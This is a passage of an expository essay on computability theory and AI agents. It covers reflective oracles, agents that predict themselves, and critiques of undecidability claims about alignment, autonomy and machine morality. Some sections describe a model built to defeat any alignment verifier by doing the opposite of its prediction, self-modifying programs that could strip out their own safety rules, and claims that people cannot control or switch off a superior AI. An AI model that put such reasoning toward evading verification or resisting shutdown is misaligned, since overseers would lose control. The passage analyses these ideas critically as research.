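The fixed-point theorem gives no method for finding a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues show that at least one is limit-computable. Their program tries answers to the first k queries, using probabilities that are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, and tests them by running each machine in the queries for k steps. If the answers pass, the program extends them to k + 1 queries with finer probabilities. If no extension passes, it goes back and tries other answers. Each level has only finitely many possible answers, and the existence theorem guarantees that some can always be extended, so the program's answer to each query converges.

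Leike and colleagues compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which gives a preliminary answer whenever it is stopped. If Emmy must decide by noon, she can use whatever probability the program has reached by then. That probability will be close to the final value if the program has run long enough, but she has no way to know whether it has. Logical inductors have a similar weakness.

More computing power cannot remove the difficulty altogether. No program that always halts can calculate a reflective oracle's probabilities to within even 1/3:

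1. Suppose there were such a program. We can write a machine T that uses it, without consulting the oracle, to estimate the probability r that the oracle returns 1 when asked whether T outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2.
2. T outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise.
3. T involves no chance, so r must be 1 if T outputs 1, and 0 if T outputs 0.
4. If r is 1, the estimate is at least 2/3 and T outputs 0. If r is 0, the estimate is at most 1/3 and T outputs 1. Both cases contradict the previous step.

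A program may still answer many particular queries correctly and on time. A reflective oracle is also weaker than a halting oracle in that no machine can use reflective oracles to solve the halting problem reliably. Leike and colleagues prove this from the fact that a reflective oracle may give arbitrary answers about machines that never halt.

### Games between machines that share an oracle

An agent with two actions can choose the better one with a single query to O. Let u₁ and u₀ be the expected values of actions 1 and 0, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent queries O about a machine that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, asking whether that probability is greater than 1/2. It takes action 1 if O returns 1, and action 0 if O returns 0. If action 1 has value 0.6 and action 0 has value 0.8, the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.4, so O returns 0 and the agent takes action 0.

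In matching pennies, let h₁ and h₂ be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player's machine outputs "heads" with probability h₂, and the second player's does so with probability 1 − h₁. If h₂ were above 1/2, the first player would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails and h₂ would be 0, a contradiction. A similar contradiction follows if h₂ is below 1/2 or if h₁ differs from 1/2. So both players choose heads with probability 1/2, which is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round.

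Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents that consult a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium in any game with finitely many players and two actions each. If a game has several equilibria, each can arise from a different reflective oracle. The players coordinate because they all consult the same oracle, whose answers in effect already fix an equilibrium.

Reflective oracles also provide a large class of strategies with a grain of truth. The class contains every strategy that a machine with access to O can carry out. If a machine might run forever, O assigns the missing probability to some action. The class also contains a weighted mixture of all these strategies and some best response to that mixture. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), emphasises that a Bayesian agent of this kind can have a grain of truth even when its environment contains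 other Bayesian agents of equal power.

Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the class because the class violates the theorem's purity condition. With the machines numbered T₁, T₂ and so on, one strategy in the class asks O at each step t whether Tₜ is more likely to choose heads, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is some machine T_k, and the two strategies must differ at step k. So no deterministic strategy in the class always takes actions that this one might take, as purity requires.

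Wyeth and colleagues avoid Foster and Young's theorem by allowing only computable payoffs, meaning those a program can calculate. O can then make the values of two actions exactly equal. The restriction is substantial because only countably many numbers are computable, so a payoff drawn from a continuous distribution is computable with probability 0.

Wyeth and colleagues prove that in a known, computable, infinitely repeated game, Bayesian players with suitable priors over this class eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. They credit Leike and colleagues with the first solution but say it did not fully state or prove an answer to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

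Bayesian players may not converge if they don't know the game. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player of matching pennies repeats "heads, heads, tails" forever and the other always chooses heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds but could win them all by always choosing heads. The second wins one third and could also win every round. Each keeps to her pattern because her prior makes it very likely that any deviation would bring a reward of 0 forever, and since she never deviates, she never discovers that this is wrong.

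Thompson sampling provides the missing exploration. The agent draws an environment at random according to her current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were real, and then draws again. If all players do this, the probability that each is playing within ε of a best response approaches 1, even in an unknown computable game. However, a best response here means the best a player can do given what has already happened. Emmy could flood the tank while exploring and still meet this standard if she then acts close to optimally with a flooded tank.

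All these results require the players to share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify this assumption for separate players in the real world, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It seems more natural for one agent to use the same oracle to predict both herself and her environment.

### Agents that predict their own actions

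Elliot Catt and colleagues designed such an agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It has one mixture for its environment and another for the strategy it is following. It takes the action that looks best if its later actions follow its own predictions, instead of planning far ahead. Catt and colleagues assumed that the resulting strategy belongs to the class of strategies the agent uses to predict itself, but did not construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies based on a reflective oracle form such a class. The theorem that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI also requires a technical condition that nobody has established for any class.

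Self-AIXI treats its strategy and its environment as independent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Its *embedded Bayesian agents* consider hypotheses about whole universes, each of which describes the agent's actions and percepts together, so an agent's actions can be evidence about other agents that resemble it. Like joint AIXI, these agents follow evidential decision theory, evaluating each action by what they would expect if they learned they had taken it.

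This can lead two copies of an agent to cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, even though neither can read the other's code. Let s be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. With the payoffs used earlier, the expected payoff is 3s for cooperating and s + 4(1 − s) = 4 − 3s for defecting. Cooperating is therefore better if s is above 2/3, and s = 1 for an agent that knows it is facing an exact copy. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues treat the other's choice as independent of their own, so even identical ones would defect.

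Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses leads agents to expect such similarities. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe an agent and 10 bits to add "and another one like it". A universe with two copies takes 1,010 bits to describe, while one with two unrelated agents of this size takes 2,000. Under a prior that halves a universe's probability for every extra bit, the universe with copies is 2⁹⁹⁰ times as probable as any particular universe with unrelated agents. But there could be nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible second agents, and their combined probability might exceed the copy's. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this kind of prior always creates some statistical connection between an agent's strategy and its environment. The connection doesn't guarantee that s is above 2/3, so the agent may need further evidence that it is facing a copy.

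The existence result of Meulemans and colleagues uses reflective oracles to construct a class of universes that includes all computable ones and in which these agents have a grain of truth. Agents with a grain of truth converge, up to a small error, to what they call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself and its similarity to the others. An *embedded equilibrium* instead accounts for the agents' true similarities, but the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence to one.

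Two copies can therefore be in a subjective embedded equilibrium without cooperating. If each believes that the other will defect regardless of its own choice, both defect, and each correctly predicts the other's action. Each is wrong about what would happen if it cooperated, but neither finds out because neither cooperates. Similarly, the agent in the five-and-ten problem can hold a false belief about the $10 bill because it never takes that bill.

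Meulemans and colleagues also present their agents as idealised models of AI systems built on foundation models, since these systems can also predict both actions and percepts. This is an analogy, because such systems have no reflective oracle and no prior over all computable universes. They must also act after limited computation, and the convergence theorem doesn't establish how accurate their predictions will be by then.

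## Undecidability arguments about AI systems and human minds

Emmy is a program by definition, so theorems about programs apply to her directly. Several writers apply the same theorems to neural networks, military drones, living organisms and mathematicians. They first have to say which program or theory represents the system, and many of their arguments go wrong at that step or when they draw a conclusion about one system from a result about its whole class.

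### Rice's theorem and alignment

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, assume an exact specification of what an AI model should do, in the form of a computable judge J. J takes an input and an output and returns 1 if the output is acceptable for that input, and 0 otherwise. Every input has at least one acceptable output, and J rejects at least one pair. A model is aligned if J accepts its output on every input.

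Alignment in this sense depends only on the function the model computes, and some programs have it while others don't, so by Rice's theorem no program can decide for every model whether it is aligned. Melo and colleagues also describe, for any proposed verifier, a model that runs the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. The program that defeats tests for self-modifications works the same way.

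This theorem is about the class of all programs, and it applies to AI models if any program counts as one. It doesn't show that the alignment of a particular model is unknowable, and Melo and colleagues don't claim that it does. They conclude that developers should build models from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify arbitrary models afterwards.

The simplest design Melo and colleagues propose is a filter. The system runs a model, passes its output to J, and substitutes an acceptable output if J rejects it. If the model always halts, the whole system is aligned, whatever the model outputs. For example, a model that estimates the probability that a photo shows a cat might return 1.3, and the filter could replace this with 1. Melo and colleagues admit that the main difficulty is defining J. Replacing outputs may also make the system less useful.

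### The cost of checking a neural network

A feedforward neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear operations, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, we can run it on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and give each result to J. Alignment is therefore decidable for such networks. But even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so there are about 10²³⁶ such images, too many to test.

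Melo and colleagues mention a faster method for networks that divide their inputs into regions and compute a linear function on each. The method checks regions instead of single inputs. However, a network with n units that switch on and off can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of active units, so there may also be too many regions to check.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying properties of networks made of units of the form max(0, z) is NP-complete. A simple construction with binary inputs, where 1 means true and 0 means false, shows why this is hard. It uses the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether a set of variables can be assigned true or false so that every clause in a list is true. A typical clause is "x₁ or not-x₂ or x₃".

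1. For each clause, add a unit that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For the clause above, this unit computes max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃), which is 1 only if x₂ is 1 and the other two are 0.
2. Add a final unit that computes max(0, 1 − s), where s is the number of false clauses.
3. The network outputs 1 if every clause is true, and 0 otherwise. So it outputs 1 on some input exactly when the clauses can all be true together.

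A fast method for checking whether such networks ever output 1 would therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly, which is impossible if P ≠ NP. This result does not depend on Rice's theorem. It concerns the hardest cases, so a particular network may still be easy to check.

### The same network in a loop

A language model generates text piece by piece and might never produce the marker that ends it, so developers cap the number of pieces. An agent that calls the model repeatedly may still run forever, even though every call ends. J also checks only single outputs, so an agent could make ten purchases that are each within a $100 limit but together exceed a total budget of $500.

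The halting problem applies to an agent with unlimited external memory. At each step, a Turing machine uses its internal state and the symbol in front of it to look up its next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move in a finite table. A small network can reproduce the table of a universal machine. If this network runs in a loop with an unlimited tape, it can run any program, so no program can decide, for all initial tape contents, whether the network will ever write some forbidden symbol.

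This theorem is about that network, and applying it to a real agent requires showing that the agent's model can follow such a table without error and that its memory can keep growing. Hibbard objected that real memory is finite. Melo and colleagues reply that checking a finite computer takes a much bigger one. For a closed system, however, the main obstacle is time. We can check whether a system with m bits of memory halts or repeats itself by running a copy and counting up to 2ᵐ steps. This requires only about 2m bits, but even with m = 100 it could take 10³⁰ steps.

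Requiring AI systems to always reach a final state, as Melo and colleagues propose, does not by itself make alignment decidable, although they claim it does. Suppose J accepts the output 0 and rejects the output 1. For any program p, let M be a model that, on input n, runs p for n steps, then outputs 1 if p has halted and 0 if it hasn't. M always halts, but it is aligned only if p never halts. A test for alignment that worked on all models of this kind would solve the halting problem.

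One of their suggestions, a counter that stops the system after a known number of steps T, does make alignment decidable, because the system can read at most T symbols of input in that time and so there are only finitely many cases to check. They also suggest penalising a system for running too long, but this guarantees nothing unless the system responds to the penalty as intended.

### Autonomy

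In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) claims to prove that some questions about the future behaviour of any truly autonomous system are undecidable. He defines an agent as autonomous if it has internal states that don't depend only on its current input, chooses actions partly based on those states, and can read and change its environment. In the proof, the agent's internal states represent the states of a universal Turing machine, and the environment serves as the machine's tape. Predicting whether the agent will reach a certain state is then the halting problem.

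The proof chooses the agent's decision rule, so it shows that some agents that meet the definition are universal. This doesn't establish Azadi's conclusion, which is about all of them. A robot that paints a tile black, then white, then black again also meets the three conditions. It has to remember which colour comes next, but its behaviour is completely predictable. Lloyd similarly moved from "some" to "all" when he argued that nobody can predict their own decisions.

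Azadi's first theorem also assumes that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals. If these goals include carrying out any computation, the agent is universal by assumption and the undecidability result follows. Applying the theorem to an animal would require showing that the animal could carry out any computation, given unlimited time and space to write. Azadi acknowledges that his framework often assumes unlimited resources.

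He also argues that if an agent were less powerful than a Turing machine, every question about its behaviour would be decidable. The models that run p for n steps are a counterexample, because they always halt but whether they are aligned is undecidable.

Azadi tries to use undecidability to distinguish autonomous systems from others, and he denies that AI systems can be autonomous. But a program with unlimited memory can meet his three conditions and be universal. Rule 110, a row of cells that update by a fixed rule, is also universal, although it has no goals.

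### Moral agency

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can’t Be Moral*, imagines a military drone on its way to destroy enemy aircraft. Civilians suddenly gather near the target, and the drone must decide whether to abort. If it fails to reach a new decision, it carries out the strike. Passamonti argues as follows:

1. A moral agent must be able to reach a decision in every situation, and in time.
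2. By the halting theorem, no "Moral Checking Machine" can determine in every case whether an artificial agent will reach a decision.
3. So nobody can guarantee that the drone will always decide.
4. So the drone is not a moral agent.

He applies this to machines that learn their moral principles from data, because he thinks nobody can inspect what they have learned.

The halting theorem supports the narrower claim that no general method can tell which arbitrary learned programs, with no limit on their running time, always decide. This doesn't prevent anyone from checking one particular drone. For example, an engineer could program the drone to take the best option it has found after two seconds, and prove from the code that it always does so. Passamonti says that his conclusion holds for neural networks, but Melo and colleagues point out that a feedforward network always finishes its calculation.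 Even if nobody could prove that a drone always decides, it might still do so.

Passamonti could object that a deadline interrupts deliberation without producing a real decision. This objection is fair for a drone that simply strikes when its time runs out, but less convincing for one that has compared the options as well as it could in two seconds, since a soldier might do the same. Passamonti also assumes that a human operator would always decide, even if only to continue, but people sometimes freeze. The halting theorem applies to human operators too if computers can simulate them, and Passamonti needs a separate argument to show that computers can't.

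### Policies that endorse their own claims

In *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency*, Alpay and Alakkad (2025) apply Löb's theorem to a policy P that endorses claims such as "this model is safe". If P's endorsements satisfy the derivability conditions, P endorses any claim φ for which it proves "if I endorse φ, then φ is true". They warn that someone could exploit this by submitting a risky claim that becomes true once P endorses it.

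The result is correct because it is Löb's theorem with "endorses" in place of "proves", but the proof given for it is invalid. That proof derives "if P endorses φ, then P endorses φ", which holds for every φ, and concludes that P endorses φ. By that reasoning, P would endorse every statement. The usual proof avoids this mistake by using a self-referential sentence.

The exploit is also less of a logical problem than it seems, because the endorsed claim is true. If a rating agency announces that a bank will survive the week, depositors may leave their money there and the bank may survive as a result. Endorsing a claim such as "someone will release this model" could likewise make it come true and cause harm, so P has to evaluate whether the outcome is desirable as well as whether the claim is true. A more serious problem arises if a policy adopts the general rule that whatever it endorses is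 true. By Löb's theorem, it then endorses every claim, including both "this model is safe" and "this model is not safe".

Löb's theorem would apply to software that certifies whatever a fixed theory proves and uses the same theory to reason about its own certificates. It is only an analogy for a safety board, since no board endorses every logical consequence of its earlier decisions. Alpay and Alakkad recommend that policies require independent evidence for claims, which is sensible for a board whether or not the theorem applies.

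### Introspection and self-improvement

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) ask what a system needs to keep improving itself without human help. They use Kleene's recursion theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code for up to T steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified program to run next. They also prove that a self-contained program with complete power to modify itself must contain a description of itself and a part that interprets that description. John von Neumann's self-reproducing machines, which carry their own blueprints, have the same structure.

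Von Neumann thought that machines below a critical level of complexity could build only simpler machines. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that self-improvement has a similar threshold, which a system crosses when it can simulate and modify itself. They say their theorems don't show whether any language model meets the conditions.

The main gap in the argument is that sustained improvement may not require complete self-modification, the ability to turn into any program. A system might improve for a long time by changing only part of its code and testing each change on outside problems, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. The theorems therefore don't establish the threshold, and the comparison with von Neumann's machines is an analogy.

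Zhang and colleagues avoid the undecidability of improvement by evaluating only what happens within T steps. A program that evaluates itself within this limit can simulate only the beginning of its own run, because a run that ends can't include a complete simulation of itself. It can still test parts of its code, such as a sorting routine.

They also argue that a language model on its own could describe itself only approximately, because its weights are numbers and not symbols. But a computer stores each weight as a finite string of bits, so a program that includes the weights can have an exact copy of them. The other obstacles they raise are practical. For example, a model's weights take up far more space than the text it can process at once, and nobody has established that deployed models can read or change their own weights.

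The evidence on what models know about themselves is mixed. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour did. Song and colleagues found no such advantage when models judged their own linguistic knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety rules must be enforced from outside a self-modifying program, because some sequence of modifications could remove any rule in its code. However, a particular program may never make those modifications. For example, a program that only ever edits its sorting routine will leave its safety rules alone. Outside enforcement may still be wise, especially when nobody can prove how the program will modify itself.

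### A survey of impossibility claims

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collect more than forty claims from mathematics, economics, control theory and AI safety, and record whether each has a proof. Their assessments differ widely:

| Claim | Proven? | Comment in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| No program decides a non-trivial property of what programs compute (Rice's theorem) | Yes | None |
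| Nobody can reliably recognise in advance that a superintelligence will harm people | Yes | Follows from Rice's theorem |
| People cannot safely control a superior intelligence | Not rigorously | Holds under degenerate conditions |
| Nobody can consistently predict exactly what a superhuman AI will do | Not rigorously | The definition of "superhuman" is unclear |
| Some AI decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible | No | Assumes that an explanation is a proof |
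| Under certain conditions, people cannot switch off an intelligent agent | No | Open, with results only under limited assumptions |

The proof about control uses self-referential paradoxes, such as an order to disobey that very order, which nobody can carry out correctly. As Brcic and Yampolskiy observe, the same proof would show that people can't control one another or even themselves. It therefore shows little about AI in particular.

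A "yes" in the table means that a theorem has been proved, but doesn't show how widely it applies. For example, the claim about recognising harm concerns arbitrary programs.

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody can prove that an AI system is perfectly safe, although probabilistic guarantees are possible. One of their reasons is that deductive systems have limits, but these limits don't prevent proofs about particular programs, such as a model with a filter. Their other reason, which doesn't depend on Gödel's theorems, is that we don't know the axioms of the physical world. This is a better reason, since a proof about a program doesn't cover a failing memory chip or a mistaken theory of how the program's outputs affect people.

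### The Lucas–Penrose argument

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Its basic form is:

1. Suppose I am a machine. Then some formal theory F proves exactly the arithmetical sentences that I can establish.
2. If F is consistent, it doesn't prove its Gödel sentence G.
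3. I can see that G is true.
4. So I can establish something that F can't prove, which contradicts the supposition.

Hilary Putnam had already answered a similar argument in 1960. I can see that G is true *if F is consistent*, but F proves this conditional too. To establish G itself, I would have to establish that F is consistent. F is supposed to prove everything I can establish, so F would then prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem F would be inconsistent.

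The argument needs the consistency of a theory that captures everything a person can establish in arithmetic, and nobody has written one down. Our good reasons to believe PA consistent therefore don't help. Human consistency isn't obvious either. Gottlob Frege built his account of arithmetic on axioms he believed to be true, but Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

Lucas replied that people correct their contradictions when they notice them, while an inconsistent machine would assert everything. But a program can also withdraw a belief when it finds a contradiction. The beliefs of such a program or person are no longer the theorems of one fixed theory, so Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

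In 1994 Penrose added an argument that assumes we know our mathematical reasoning is sound. David Chalmers answered that this assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not we are machines. Smullyan's reasoners illustrate the problem, since any who trusts all her own beliefs ends up believing everything. Humans may not meet Smullyan's conditions, but then Penrose needs another account of how they know they are sound.

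A weaker conclusion can be proved. If the arithmetical sentences that a person can establish include the consistency of a consistent formal theory, that theory can't prove exactly those sentences. Gödel argued in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are arithmetical problems it can never solve. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that Lucas had shown at most that a person who is a machine can't know which machine they are.

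Even that depends on what the knowledge includes. Emmy can read her source code and know exactly which program she is, but if her beliefs are the theorems of PA, and PA is consistent, she can't prove that her beliefs are consistent.
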